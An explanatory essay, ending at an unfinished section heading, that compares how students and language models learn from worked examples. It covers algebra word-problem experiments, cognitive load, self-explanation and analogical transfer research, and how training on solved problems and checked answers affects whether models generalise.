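# Learning from worked examples in people and language models: what success on familiar problems shows about novel reasoning

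## Worked examples and the limits of a right answer

A worked example presents a problem together with the steps of its solution. Mathematics and physics textbooks contain many of them, as does the text on which developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. After studying worked examples, both people and language models can solve more problems of the same kind. It is harder to tell whether they could also solve a new kind of problem, because a solver can get the familiar ones right by reusing a memorised routine. Psychologists have studied this question in students for decades, and AI researchers now run closely related tests on models.

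One algebra problem is enough to introduce the terms. Reed and Bolstad (1991), in *Use of Examples and Procedures in Problem Solving*, gave it to college students with a detailed solution. Ann can type a manuscript in 10 hours and Florence can type it in 5. How long do they need if they work together? Problems like this fit a single equation:

rate₁ × time₁ + rate₂ × time₂ = tasks completed

Ann types 1/10 of the manuscript in an hour and Florence types 1/5. If both work for h hours, their shares must add up to one manuscript:

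1/10 × h + 1/5 × h = 1

The left side comes to 3h/10, so h is 10/3, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

In one follow-up problem, Bob can paint a house in 12 hours, Jim can paint it in 10, and they work together. The same steps give h/12 + h/10 = 1, and the answer is about 5 hours 27 minutes. In a second problem, Ann and Florence type at the same speeds as before, but Florence works an hour longer than Ann, and the student must find how long Ann works. Florence's time is now h + 1, so the equation becomes h/10 + (h + 1)/5 = 1, and Ann works for 2 hours 40 minutes. A student who copies the original solution line by line will use h for both times and wrongly answer 3 hours 20 minutes.

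### Templates, procedures and kinds of change

Bob and Jim's problem differs from the example only in surface changes, meaning new wording, names, numbers or setting that leave the solution steps the same. Florence's extra hour is a structural change, which makes the familiar steps wrong or insufficient. The equation still applies, but the solver can no longer enter the same h for both workers. Reed and Bolstad built their theory on this observation. They treat the equation as a template with slots. An example shows how to fill the slots in one case, and students get stuck when a slot needs a value of a different form.

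A solution template is a stored sequence of steps that a solver reuses by putting new values into its slots. For the typing problem, the steps might be to turn each worker's hours into a fraction, write h after both fractions, set the sum equal to 1, and solve for h. A cruder template is to multiply the two workers' hours and divide by their sum. This gives the correct answers of 50/15 for Ann and Florence and 120/22 for Bob and Jim, and a student could use it for years without knowing what a rate is.

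A general procedure is one that still works when the conditions assumed in the studied examples change. The typing example implicitly assumes that both people work equally long and that nobody has started the job. A solver with a general procedure calculates each person's contribution from that person's own rate and time, then sets the total equal to the remaining work. Reed and Bolstad wrote rules of this sort for some of their students. One rule was to enter h + 3 for the time of someone who works three hours more than the unknown h, and another was to enter a number less than 1 for the tasks when the job is already partly finished.

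A problem type is a set of problems that one procedure solves, so which problems belong to it depends on the procedure. Bob and Jim's problem is the same type as the example under either description above, but the one with Florence's extra hour is the same type only for someone who has the wider procedure.

How alike two problems look can be a misleading guide to whether they are solved the same way. Suppose a van covers the road between two towns in 10 hours and a coach covers it in 5, and they set out towards each other at the same moment from opposite ends. They meet after 3 hours 20 minutes, which is found with the same equation that Ann and Florence needed, although nobody in this story shares a task. The two problems are isomorphic, which means that they have the same solution structure but different story contexts. Reed, Ackinclose and Voss use the term in this sense in *Selecting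 analogous problems*. A solver who sees that both stories involve two contributions adding up to a whole has a schema, an abstract representation of what problems of one type have in common.

Transfer is the use of what someone learned on one problem to solve another. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that it depends on the elements two situations share, and transfer is still usually called near if the two problems are alike and far if they are not. Moving from typing to house painting is near transfer, and moving from typing to the van and the coach is farther. But these labels leave out whether the old solution still works. Florence's extra hour changes only a few words of the original problem, so the transfer is very near, but students have to modify the solution, which they don't have to do for the van and the coach. Reed, Dempster and Ettinger (1985),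 in *Usefulness of analogous solutions for solving algebra word problems*, drew this distinction by calling problems "equivalent" if a studied solution applies directly and "similar" if students have to modify it.

### How solved problems reach a language model

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the units of a network. An algorithm sets these weights during training by adjusting them whenever the model's output misses the target.

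Solved problems enter this process at three points. The first is pre-training, in which developers train the model on billions or trillions of pieces of content, much of it from the internet. This content includes textbook pages and answered homework questions. It may also include problems that a researcher later uses as a test, or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Outsiders can seldom rule out contamination because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers disclose little about their training data.

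The next point is fine-tuning on solutions, further training in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, set out the standard form. Each training item pairs a question x with a response y, which consists of the reasoning steps followed by the answer, and training minimises

−Σ log π(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x)

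Here π is the probability that the model assigns to token t of the written solution, given the question and the solution up to that token. Training on the typing problem thus makes each part of its solution more probable in its place, including the "1/10". The solutions often come from a stronger model, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models that needed as few as 1,000 such examples.

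Yu and colleagues suggest that long written solutions push a model to learn problem-solving methods rather than surface correlations. But a model can lower the sum in the formula by learning either the general procedure or a template that produces the same tokens. Their survey also lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the method's known weaknesses.

Finally, a user can put solved problems in the prompt, the text the model receives when it is used. Someone might paste in Ann and Florence's solution and then ask about Bob and Jim. When the model uses such examples without any change to its weights, this is called in-context learning. It resembles a student working with the book open. The model retains nothing from an example once it leaves the prompt.

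In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model instead tries problems and earns a reward when its answer passes a check. The check can be a simple program, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match comparison (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts at the typing problem reach the right answer, 3 hours 20 minutes. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm scales these differences, then uses them to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero, so the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

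In reinforcement learning, no one supplies the steps, so it is closer to practice than to studying examples. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the stages of training to the parts of a textbook in a post that Limboy reproduces. Pre-training corresponds to the exposition, fine-tuning to the worked problems, and reinforcement learning to the end-of-chapter exercises, for which the student has the final answer but no solution. At the time, Karpathy considered this kind of practice an emerging frontier. In a December 2025 review of the year, which Willison (2025) quotes, he described it as a major new stage of training.

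The evidence that practice produces general procedures while example study produces templates is mixed. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons often gave reinforcement learning far more material than fine-tuning. In their own baseline set-up, reinforcement learning had eight attempts per problem, while fine-tuning had one written solution. When they equalised the numbers, fine-tuning on mathematics carried over to other kinds of reasoning about as well as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning is also limited by its reward, which depends only on the final answer. An attempt that reaches 3 hours 20 minutes by the crude multiply-and-divide shortcut gets the same reward as one that works through the rates.

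### Two explanations of the same success

A teacher's marking has the same limitation as that reward if it checks only the final answer. The table shows what a solver would answer using the template from the typing example and using the general procedure, assuming no arithmetic errors.

| Problem | Template | General procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Florence, as studied | 3 h 20 min | 3 h 20 min |
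| Bob and Jim paint a house | 5 h 27 min | 5 h 27 min |
| Florence works an hour longer: how long does Ann work? | 3 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min |
| Ann and Florence start with a third of the manuscript typed | 3 h 20 min | 2 h 13 min |

Suppose a student gets Bob and Jim's problem right. An observer would expect this whether the student used the template or the general procedure, so the answer gives hardly any reason to favor either explanation. It is some evidence against a third explanation, that the student learned nothing from the example and is guessing. But a hundred more correct answers with new names and numbers would mainly show that the student's routine is reliable, without showing which routine it is.

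Only problems on which the explanations predict different answers, such as those in the last two rows, can distinguish between them. Even on those problems, it matters which wrong answer a student gives. The template predicts 3 hours 20 minutes for the problem with Florence's extra hour, whereas a student who understands the problem but slips in the arithmetic could give almost any answer. A correct answer may not show understanding either, because the student may have studied another example with unequal hours and stored a second template. Reed and Bolstad gave some of their students such an example.

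In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy alone is weak evidence of reasoning in models too, because qualitatively different mechanisms can produce the same answers. They imagine one model that has seen three school-style word problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to work out its fourth problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern on its 10,001st. This is a thought experiment, and a model with heavy exposure may also have learned a general procedure, but such exposure is normal for language models. The fairly small model that Hou and colleagues started with already solved 88.6% of GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, before any of the extra training in their study. We can't tell from a score like that whether a model has learned many templates or can reason about arithmetic.

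Real solvers mix the template with the general procedure. In Reed and Bolstad's theory, students build an equation one value at a time, first by matching the example, then by consulting rules if they have any, and otherwise by falling back on general knowledge. A student facing Florence's extra hour could copy four of the five values from the example and reason out only the fifth. Models also show a mixture, of familiarity and reasoning. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that pairs questions about factual documents with structurally identical questions about fictitious ones, recorded accuracy drops of up to 15.7% on the fictitious versions. The wrong answers seldom repeated the real-world facts, so plain recall does not explain the gap. Familiarity seems to have helped the models reason about the text in front of them, though how it did so is unknown.

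It is more useful to ask how far a solver's competence extends than whether the solver "really" reasons or "merely" remembers, which in most cases has no clean answer. How far the competence extends can depend on how the solver acquired it. Bassok and Holyoak (1989) taught students either an algebra topic or a physics topic with the same underlying mathematics. Students who had learned the algebra recognised that their method applied to the physics problems, but those who had learned the physics almost never applied their method to the algebra.

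We can picture the extent as a series of changes to the typing problem. A solver may handle new numbers but fail when the setting changes from typing to a road. Another may handle the road but fail when the hours are unequal, or handle unequal hours but fail when a third typist adds a term to the equation. Even the rate equation holds only if each typist works as fast in company as alone. If Ann and Florence must share one keyboard, a solver who adds their rates will get the wrong answer.

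## What people can do after studying a worked example

Students who study worked examples usually solve later problems of the same type faster, and with fewer errors, than students who spend the time solving problems unaided. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect. Some of these experiments also tested students on problems that differed slightly from the examples, and found that the benefit was much smaller or absent.

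### Faster and more accurate on the same type

In 1985 the educational psychologists Sweller and Cooper published five experiments on algebra problems, such as rearranging an equation to isolate one letter. At the time, many teachers and researchers believed that students learn to solve problems by solving lots of them. The first experiment compared Year 9, Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solution methods. These results fitted the idea that skill in algebra depends on a large stock of schemas.

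The other four experiments tested whether worked examples build that stock faster than practice does. Some students solved a series of problems, while others alternated between studying a solved problem and solving a similar one. Studying the examples took much less time than solving the same problems, and the students who studied them were quicker and more accurate on similar test problems. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*, students who studied examples in the fifth experiment took about half the time to solve the test problems and made a fifth as many errors, with study time held equal.

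Both gains appeared only on test problems with the same structure as the studied ones. On problems with even modest variations, the example group did no better than the practice group, though this doesn't mean that the students couldn't solve them. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners' grasp of the general rules of algebra extends to only a few schemas, and that beginners may need considerable practice on a wider range of problems to abstract the rules.

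### Working memory and the expertise reversal effect

The usual explanation for the effect starts from working memory, which lets a person hold and work on only a few items at once. In a 1998 review, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas illustrate this with the problem of finding how far a car travels in 1 minute if it accelerates uniformly from rest to 2 km per minute. A beginner typically works backwards from the goal. Distance is average speed times time, but the problem doesn't state the average speed, so the beginner must first work it out as half the final speed, or 1 km per minute. The distance is therefore 1 km.

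During this search, the beginner has to keep track of the goal, the subgoal, the known values and the equations that might connect them. The beginner gets the right answer but has little capacity left to notice that the same two steps would solve any problem of this type. Sweller and others developed cognitive load theory from such observations. According to the theory, a worked example removes the search, so the beginner can attend to each step and when to use it.

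In most of the early experiments, researchers inferred mental load from how long students took. Later, they asked students to rate their own effort on a nine-point scale. Examples that fail to help provide more specific evidence. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes experiments by Tarmizi and Sweller on circle geometry, in which the worked examples kept the diagram separate from the explanation. Students who studied these examples did no better than students who solved problems, and they were slower on the final test. When the researchers wrote the explanations into the diagram, the advantage of examples returned. The theory predicts this, because a reader who has to hold a sentence in mind while looking for the angle it describes has less capacity left for the solution.

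Worked examples lose their advantage for people who already know a problem type, and can be worse than practice. This is called the expertise reversal effect. A beginner looking at 3x + 5 = 8 has to handle the numbers, the letter and the operations separately, while someone with a schema for such equations sees a single familiar type. The schema already provides the guidance an example would offer, so reading the steps adds work but no new information. Motivation may also contribute, since practised students can find worked solutions dull.

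Atkinson and colleagues connect this to Anderson, Fincham and Douglass's theory of how skills develop. Learners first relate each new problem to a known example. They then form rules they can put into words, and with longer practice they apply these rules quickly and without much attention. Finally, people who have practised many kinds of problems can often retrieve a solution directly from memory. The stages overlap, and examples are most useful in the first stage and at the start of the second. If the theory is right, an expert's instant answer to a familiar problem may involve less reasoning than a beginner's slow one.

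### Whether more study brings transfer

Sweller and Cooper's 1985 conclusion suggested that transfer might appear once students had learned more. Corbett, Wagner and MacLaren (2013) report that in the pair's 1987 follow-up, studying worked examples led to better transfer to novel problems than unassisted problem solving did. So the limit found in 1985 was not fixed. But the 1987 result compares two groups, and the better group could still have failed on many of the new problems.

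Summaries of this research can also make the transfer sound wider than it was. In a review, Sweller and colleagues describe the 1985 and 1987 studies together as showing that examples improved students' ability to solve "new algebra problems". In the 1985 study, the problems that showed the improvement were new only in their surface details. Sweller and colleagues also caution that heavy use of examples can leave learners with stereotyped solution patterns, which may get in the way of new solutions.

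One possible remedy is to vary the problems people study. Sweller and colleagues warn that learners may not build effective schemas from a series of very similar examples, and Likourezos and Kalyuga cite earlier studies suggesting that varied tasks may improve transfer.

### When the studied solution needs a small change

Reed and colleagues ran four experiments on word problems with college algebra students. Each student saw the solution to a distance, mixture or work problem and then tried others from the same category. In the first experiment, seeing the solution did not raise the number of correct answers on either equivalent or similar problems, the two kinds distinguished above.

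In the next two experiments, the researchers either let students consult the solution while they worked or gave them a more elaborate one. Both changes improved performance on equivalent problems but not on similar ones. Forgetting can't explain the failure of students who had the solution in front of them. In the fourth experiment, students showed some transfer to similar problems that differed in complexity, but they still relied too heavily on filling in the slots of the equation without thinking enough about what each quantity meant.

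### One, two and three changes

If students get stuck on slots that need a new kind of value, a set of rules for producing such values should help them. Reed and Bolstad tested this with 65 students from two college algebra classes. After a three-minute attempt at the problem about Ann and Florence, the students had five minutes to study their instructional material. Twenty-two received the detailed solution, 21 received the equation with a set of written rules, and 22 received both. They all then had 16 minutes to write equations for eight new problems. They could look back at their material throughout, so the test measured their use of a solution rather than their memory of it.

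The eight problems differed from the example in up to three ways. Bob and Jim's house painting had no structural change. Three problems had one change each:

- Susan can sew a dress in 9 hours and Sherry is three times as fast, so the student must work out Sherry's rate from Susan's.
- A novice works 2 hours longer than an expert, so their times differ.
- Bill and his son have already mowed a third of the lawn, so less than one whole task remains.

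Three more problems combined two of these changes, and the last combined all three. In that one, John needs 6 hours to sort a stack of mail, and Paul works at twice John's speed. They sort a fifth of the stack before a break, then finish it together, with Paul working an hour longer than John. The student must find how long John works. The table compares the five values the student needs with those in the example.

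| Slot in the equation | Ann and Florence | John and Paul | Same form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rate | 1/10 | 1/6 | Yes |
| First time | h | h | Yes |
| Second rate | 1/5 | 2/6 | No |
| Second time | h | h + 1 | No |
| Tasks | 1 | 4/5 | No |

The equation is therefore h/6 + 2(h + 1)/6 = 4/5, and John works for 56 minutes. None of the 22 students who had only the example wrote a correct equation for this problem, although 82% of them had written one for the problem about Bob and Jim.

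### A formula for the decline

Reed and Bolstad used their theory of how students fill the slots to predict how the scores should fall. An equation is correct only if all five of its values are correct, and each of the three ways of getting a value has its own chance of success:

- m is the chance of getting a value right by matching it to the example.
- r is the chance of getting it right by applying a written rule.
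- g is the chance of getting it right from general knowledge.

If success on one value doesn't depend on success on the others, the chance of a correct equation is the product of the five separate chances. For an equation with x matched values, y values from rules and z from general knowledge, this gives

P(correct) = mˣ · rʸ · gᶻ

where x + y + z = 5. A student with only the example can match all five values in Bob and Jim's problem, so the chance of success is m⁵. One change replaces a matched value with one from general knowledge, which gives m⁴g. Two changes give m³g² and three give m²g³. Students who also have the rules use those for the changed values, so r takes the place of g. Students with only the rules need them for every value, and their chance is r⁵ however many changes there are.

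To estimate the three chances, Reed and Bolstad took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P = x log m + y log r + z log g

They could then fit m, r and g to the observed scores by ordinary linear regression. The best estimates were m = 0.96, r = 0.65 and g = 0.45. For one change and no rules, the prediction is 0.96⁴ × 0.45, or about 0.38. The next table compares the predictions from these rounded estimates with the observed percentages of correct equations. Some of these predictions are a percentage point higher than the published ones, presumably because of the rounding.

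| Changes | Example only, predicted | Example only, observed | Example and rules, predicted | Example and rules, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m⁵ = 82% | 82% | m⁵ = 82% | 82% |
| 1 | m⁴g = 38% | 36% | m⁴r = 55% | 42% |
| 2 | m³g² = 18% | 18% | m³r² = 37% | 30% |
| 3 | m²g³ = 8% | 0% | m²r³ = 25% | 14% |

Under the formula, each change multiplies the score by a constant. The constant is g/m, or about 0.47, without the rules, so each change roughly halves the number of correct equations. With the rules it is r/m, or about 0.68. The formula predicts a score of 12% at every level for students who had only the rules, but they scored 19%, 19%, 17% and 5%.

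The rules helped less than Reed and Bolstad had hoped. Averaged over the four levels, the group with both kinds of material got 42% of equations right and the example group got 34%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some students may have ignored the rules. Reed and Bolstad cite experiments by LeFevre and Dixon in which the written instructions contradicted the example, and most people followed the example.

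The averages also combine changes that differed widely in difficulty. Among students who had only the example, 55% handled the change of rate and 36% the partly finished task, but only 18% handled the unequal hours. Notation may explain part of the difficulty with unequal hours. Reed and Bolstad required brackets around a time such as h + 2, so a student who knew that the novice worked longer but left out the brackets got no credit.

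### How far to trust the formula

The formula accounts for 94% of the variance in the twelve group scores. That is a good fit for three parameters, but it was easier to achieve than it sounds, because two of the scores, both 82%, are so far above the rest that they supply about two-thirds of the variance, and m alone accounts for both. The errors also follow a pattern, since the predictions for three changes were too high in all three groups.

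The estimates were also poor for single values. Reed and Bolstad later marked each value separately. Students with the example got 77% of the matchable values right, compared with an estimate of 96%. On the changed values, students with only the example got 37% right (estimated 45%), and those who also had the rules got 50% right (estimated 65%). Students with only the rules got 46% of their values right (estimated 65%).

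A formula can predict whole equations well but single values badly if errors cluster. If students got each matchable value right 77% of the time and their errors were scattered at random, they would get all five right in only 27% of cases (0.77⁵), yet 82% wrote a correct equation for Bob and Jim. Their errors were concentrated in certain equations, which had more wrong values than the formula predicted. Students also left 62 of the 520 equations blank, and each blank counted as five wrong values. The regression used only the proportion of fully correct equations, so a blank lowered the estimates no more than an equation with one wrong value. The parameters are therefore best read as a summary of how fast success on whole equations declines.

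The fit also doesn't establish that students built their equations one value at a time. Reed and Bolstad compared their theory with a cruder one, in which a student tries the example and the rules separately and succeeds if either works. The two theories were about equally accurate for students who had an example and the rules. The value-by-value theory was more accurate only for students in a second experiment who had two examples.

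Reed and Bolstad also checked whether several changes in one problem overload students who can handle each change alone. There was little sign of overload with two changes. In 36 cases a student solved both of the relevant one-change problems, and in 33 of those the student also solved the problem that combined them. Only six students solved all three one-change problems, and three of them failed the problem that combined all three changes. Six students are too few to be sure, but overload would explain why the formula's predictions for three changes were too high.

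### Adding a second example

The second experiment involved 174 psychology students in six groups of 29. Reed and Bolstad rewrote the rules to make them clearer and added a complex example with all three changes. In this example, Jill can complete an audit in 12 hours, Barbara is three times as fast, an eighth of the audit is already done, and Barbara works 2 hours longer. One group received both this solution and the one for Ann and Florence. Together, the two solutions contained every form of value that the test problems required.

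Students with both examples got 70% of the equations right on average, compared with 48% for those with the simple example and the rules, and 38% for those with only the simple example. Students with only the rules got 7%, even though the rules were meant to be clearer than before. The two-example group often had to take four values from one solution and the fifth from the other, and did this quite well.

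The results for three of the groups show how little a score on familiar problems reveals about performance on changed ones.

| Material studied | No changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 79% | 14% |
| Simple example and rules | 76% | 28% |
| Simple and complex examples | 90% | 55% |

An assessor who saw only the first column would judge the first two groups nearly equal, with the example-only group slightly ahead. But on the problem with three changes, the group with the rules scored twice as high as the example-only group. The third group's 55% is hard to interpret because students who had studied Jill and Barbara's audit could solve the problem of John and Paul by matching, since it needed no new form of value. Counting changes from the simple example therefore overstates how novel the problem was for them.

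A wording error in the experiment shows that many of these students were matching. The researchers had accidentally changed one word in the last problem, so that John worked the extra hour instead of Paul. Students therefore had to find the time of the person who worked more, whereas in the complex example and the other test problems with unequal hours they had to find the time of the person who worked less. Many students who had studied the complex example still assigned h and h + 1 as in that example. Reed and Bolstad accepted this reversed answer, and the scores above include it.

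The more lenient marking made almost no difference to the groups without the complex example. It raised the average over the four levels by about five points in the groups that had that example. The last problem makes up a quarter of that average, so about a fifth of these students must have given the extra hour to the wrong man. With strict marking, the two-example group's score falls from 55% to about a third.

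## Why some learners get beyond the example

Some of the students who had studied Jill and Barbara's audit adapted its solution, while others copied it. Psychologists explain such differences by dividing transfer into steps, any of which can fail.

To apply the solution of Ann and Florence's typing problem to the problem about the van and the coach, a learner must first have understood why it adds two shares of the work. The learner must then notice that the typing problem is relevant to the road problem, and map one onto the other, so that the road corresponds to the manuscript and the two vehicles to the two typists. A learner who does all this may form a schema, which makes the next such problem easier to recognise.

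### Explaining an example to oneself

Textbook examples usually list the steps of a solution without the reasons for them. *Self-Explanations*, a 1989 study by Chi, Bassok and colleagues, examined how students fill in the reasons for themselves. Eight students who had never taken college physics spent 8 to 29 hours over several weeks learning mechanics from a university textbook. They had to answer questions about the main chapter correctly before they saw its three worked examples, about a block hanging from strings, a block on a slope and a pulley. After each line of an example, the students said aloud what they understood.

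In the first example, a block of weight W hangs by a string from a knot, and two more strings hold the knot up at angles of 30° and 45° to the horizontal. Nothing moves, so the forces on the knot must cancel, both sideways and vertically:

F₁ cos 30° = F₂ cos 45°

F₁ sin 30° + F₂ sin 45° = W

The two upper strings therefore carry about 0.73W and 0.90W. The textbook treats the knot as the body on which the forces act, but gives no reason. The knot is the right choice because all three strings pull on it, while only one of them touches the block. A student who works this out can also solve a problem in which ropes hold down a balloon that pulls upwards.

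The students then tried 12 isomorphic problems, four for each example, and seven problems from the end of the chapter. Chi and colleagues split the students by score into a stronger and a weaker half.

| | Four stronger students | Four weaker students |
|---|---|---|
| Score on isomorphic problems | 96% | 62% |
| Score on end-of-chapter problems | 68% | 30% |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
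| Remarks about not understanding, per example | 9.3 | 1.1 |

The two groups also gave different kinds of explanations. Nearly all of the stronger students' explanations gave a reason for a step, a consequence of it or its purpose, while more than a third of the weaker students' only described the diagram. Three of the four stronger students said they didn't understand why the knot should be treated as the body, and none of the weaker students said this. Noticing such a gap usually prompted the stronger students to work out an explanation.

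The stronger and weaker students started with a similar grasp of the theory. Before the examples, both groups stated Newton's laws in their own words and mentioned 5.5 of 12 components on average. While explaining the examples, the stronger students brought in three more components each, and the weaker students almost none. Later, both groups went back to the examples while solving most of the isomorphic problems. The stronger students looked up a line or two for something specific, but the weaker ones reread about 13 lines at a time, apparently looking for an equation to copy.

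Chi and colleagues call success on very similar problems the weakest way to detect understanding, because students can often solve them with a solution template. They prefer problems that students can't solve by copying, and above all students' explanations. The weaker students' scores fit this view, since they solved most of the isomorphic problems but fewer than a third of the end-of-chapter ones. Yet the stronger students outscored them by almost as much on the isomorphic problems (34 points) as on the end-of-chapter ones (38 points). One reason may be that some isomorphic problems were not very similar to the examples. In one, gravity had half its normal strength.

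The researchers used the scores to form the two groups, so their finding is that the groups studied differently, not that their scores differed. Each group had only four students, so one unusual student could shift its average considerably. One of the stronger students explained little while studying and more while solving. The study also does not show that explaining caused the success. Keener or quicker students may explain more and also score better, and the stronger students spent longer on each example, 13 minutes compared with about 7 for the weaker ones.

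### Whether prompts to explain help

To find out whether explaining causes learning, researchers have to prompt some learners to explain and compare them with learners who weren't prompted. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 69 such comparisons and found an average benefit of g = 0.55, where g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.55 means the average prompted learner does better than about 71% of unprompted learners.

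A later analysis seems to contradict this. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies and found that worked examples raised mathematics performance by an average of g = 0.48. The gain was smaller when the examples came with prompts to explain them. This was surprising because such prompts are meant to make learners explain how a procedure connects with the concepts behind it, as Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) noted in a poster on the same project, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*.

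The two analyses made different comparisons. Bisra and colleagues compared learners who had prompts with learners who did not. Barbieri and colleagues compared learners who studied examples with learners who had more standard teaching, such as solving practice problems, according to a University of Delaware summary. They then tested whether the gain of 0.48 from studying examples was larger or smaller in lessons with prompts. Those lessons may also have differed from the others in topic, length or student age. Learning and the Brain, which runs conferences for teachers, reported that adding prompts "reduced learning", but a smaller average gain across different lessons doesn't show that the prompts caused the reduction.

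The benefit that Bisra and colleagues found also varied with the circumstances. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the breakdown:

| Comparisons included | Average benefit (g) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Learners studied a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Learners studied worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |
| Prompted learners spent more time | 0.72 | 16 |
| All learners spent equal time | 0.41 | 5 |
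| Other learners got no added explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| Other learners got a teacher's or text's explanation | 0.35 | 6 |

Some of these categories are small, and the differences by task and by time were not statistically significant. Still, from these figures, 0.55 seems too high for worked examples, and part of the benefit may come from extra study time or from having any explanation at all. The average benefit on transfer tests was 0.53, so it was not confined to familiar problems.

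The quality of the explanations may account for the rest of the disagreement. According to Learning and the Brain, Barbieri and colleagues suspected that many students' explanations were poor. If someone had prompted the weaker students in Chi and colleagues' study to say more, for example, they might have described the diagram further, which would have taken time and attention. On balance, explaining an example probably helps people learn from it, but asking for an explanation doesn't guarantee a useful one.

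### Noticing that an old solution applies

People can understand a solution and still fail to think of it when they need it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, demonstrated this with psychologist Karl Duncker's puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

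Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road to it will explode under a large force but not under a small group. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and reach the fortress at the same time. To use the story, a reader has to match its parts to parts of the medical problem.

| The general's story | The doctor's problem |
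|---|---|
| Fortress in the middle of the country | Tumour inside the body |
| Army | Rays |
| A large force would set off the mines | Strong rays would destroy healthy tissue |
| One small group could not take the fortress | One weak ray could not destroy the tumour |
| Small groups converge along many roads | Weak rays converge from many directions |

The two problems differ in their details. The mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would themselves do the damage. Gick and Holyoak point out that the problems correspond only at a more abstract level, where both rule out a direct attack at full strength. But people handled this difference easily. In the first experiment, all ten participants who read the story and were free to reread it found the converging solution when the experimenter asked them to use the story as a hint. None of the ten who had no story found it.

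In the fourth experiment, participants memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test, and then attempted the medical problem. When the experimenter mentioned that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 participants (92%) found the solution, compared with 3 of 15 (20%) who weren't told this. The two groups remembered the story equally well.

The comparison separates noticing from mapping. Without the hint, a person has to do both:

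P(solves without hint) = P(notices) × P(solves once it is noticed)

If the hint only ensures that participants notice they can use the stories, the last term is about 0.92, and the chance of noticing without it is 0.20/0.92, or about 22%. The figure was probably lower, because two of the three successful participants gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories.

Distraction by the irrelevant stories explained only part of the difficulty. In the fifth experiment, participants read only the general's story, and 43% found the solution before the hint, including two who found it before reading the story. The hint brought the total to 76%. In a comparison group that read an irrelevant story, 10% succeeded. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) describes the same pattern in later research, where people usually apply a solution well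 once reminded of it but often fail to recall it in a new context.

### Forming a schema from several stories

A person who remembers the general's solution as the idea of converging weak forces may be more likely to think of it in a hospital than one who remembers it as a fact about armies. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, comparing two cases can produce such an idea because the structure they share becomes more noticeable, and the learner may keep it as an abstract schema. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tested this by adding a story about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water all at once. Participants who read two stories solved the medical problem more often than those who read one. People whose written comparison of the stories included the main features of the converging solution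 also succeeded more often.

In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) then tested whether the second story is enough or whether people have to compare the two, and how long the benefit lasts. The table combines results from three of their five experiments.

| What students did before the medical problem | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
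|---|---|---|
| Read two stories | 16% | 74% |
| Read and compared two stories | 47% | 68% |
| Compared two stories, then spent 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two stories a week earlier | 7% | 47% |
| Answered detailed questions on three stories a week earlier | 74% | 91% |

Comparing the stories raised the number of students who found the solution unprompted from three to nine out of 19, but it did not raise the total who had found it after the hint. The comparison therefore seems to have helped students notice that the stories were relevant. Most students could use the stories anyway once the experimenter pointed out their relevance.

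The advantage disappeared when students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for a different study. Their unprompted success fell to 11%, about the rate for people who have read no story at all. They had not forgotten the stories, because 71% succeeded in the end. Catrambone and Holyoak conclude that the change of context, rather than the passing of time, was the main obstacle, since waiting a week made little further difference. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate could not fall much below 11%. An earlier experiment they cite, by Spencer and Weisberg, provides better evidence because a change of context sharply reduced transfer even without a delay.

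The last row of the table shows that people can overcome both obstacles, but the students in that row had a lot of help. They studied a third story, about lighting a model ship in an aquarium with several dim spotlights, and some of them solved it as a problem. The researchers also reworded the medical problem to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once". And the questions led students almost all the way to the schema. For one question, they had to rewrite a sentence about soldiers and a fortress in more general words, and the model answer described a large force that cannot be aimed at a target from one direction. The 74% shows that people can apply an abstract idea in a new field a week later, but not that they would have extracted the idea from the stories by themselves.

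### From algebra to physics

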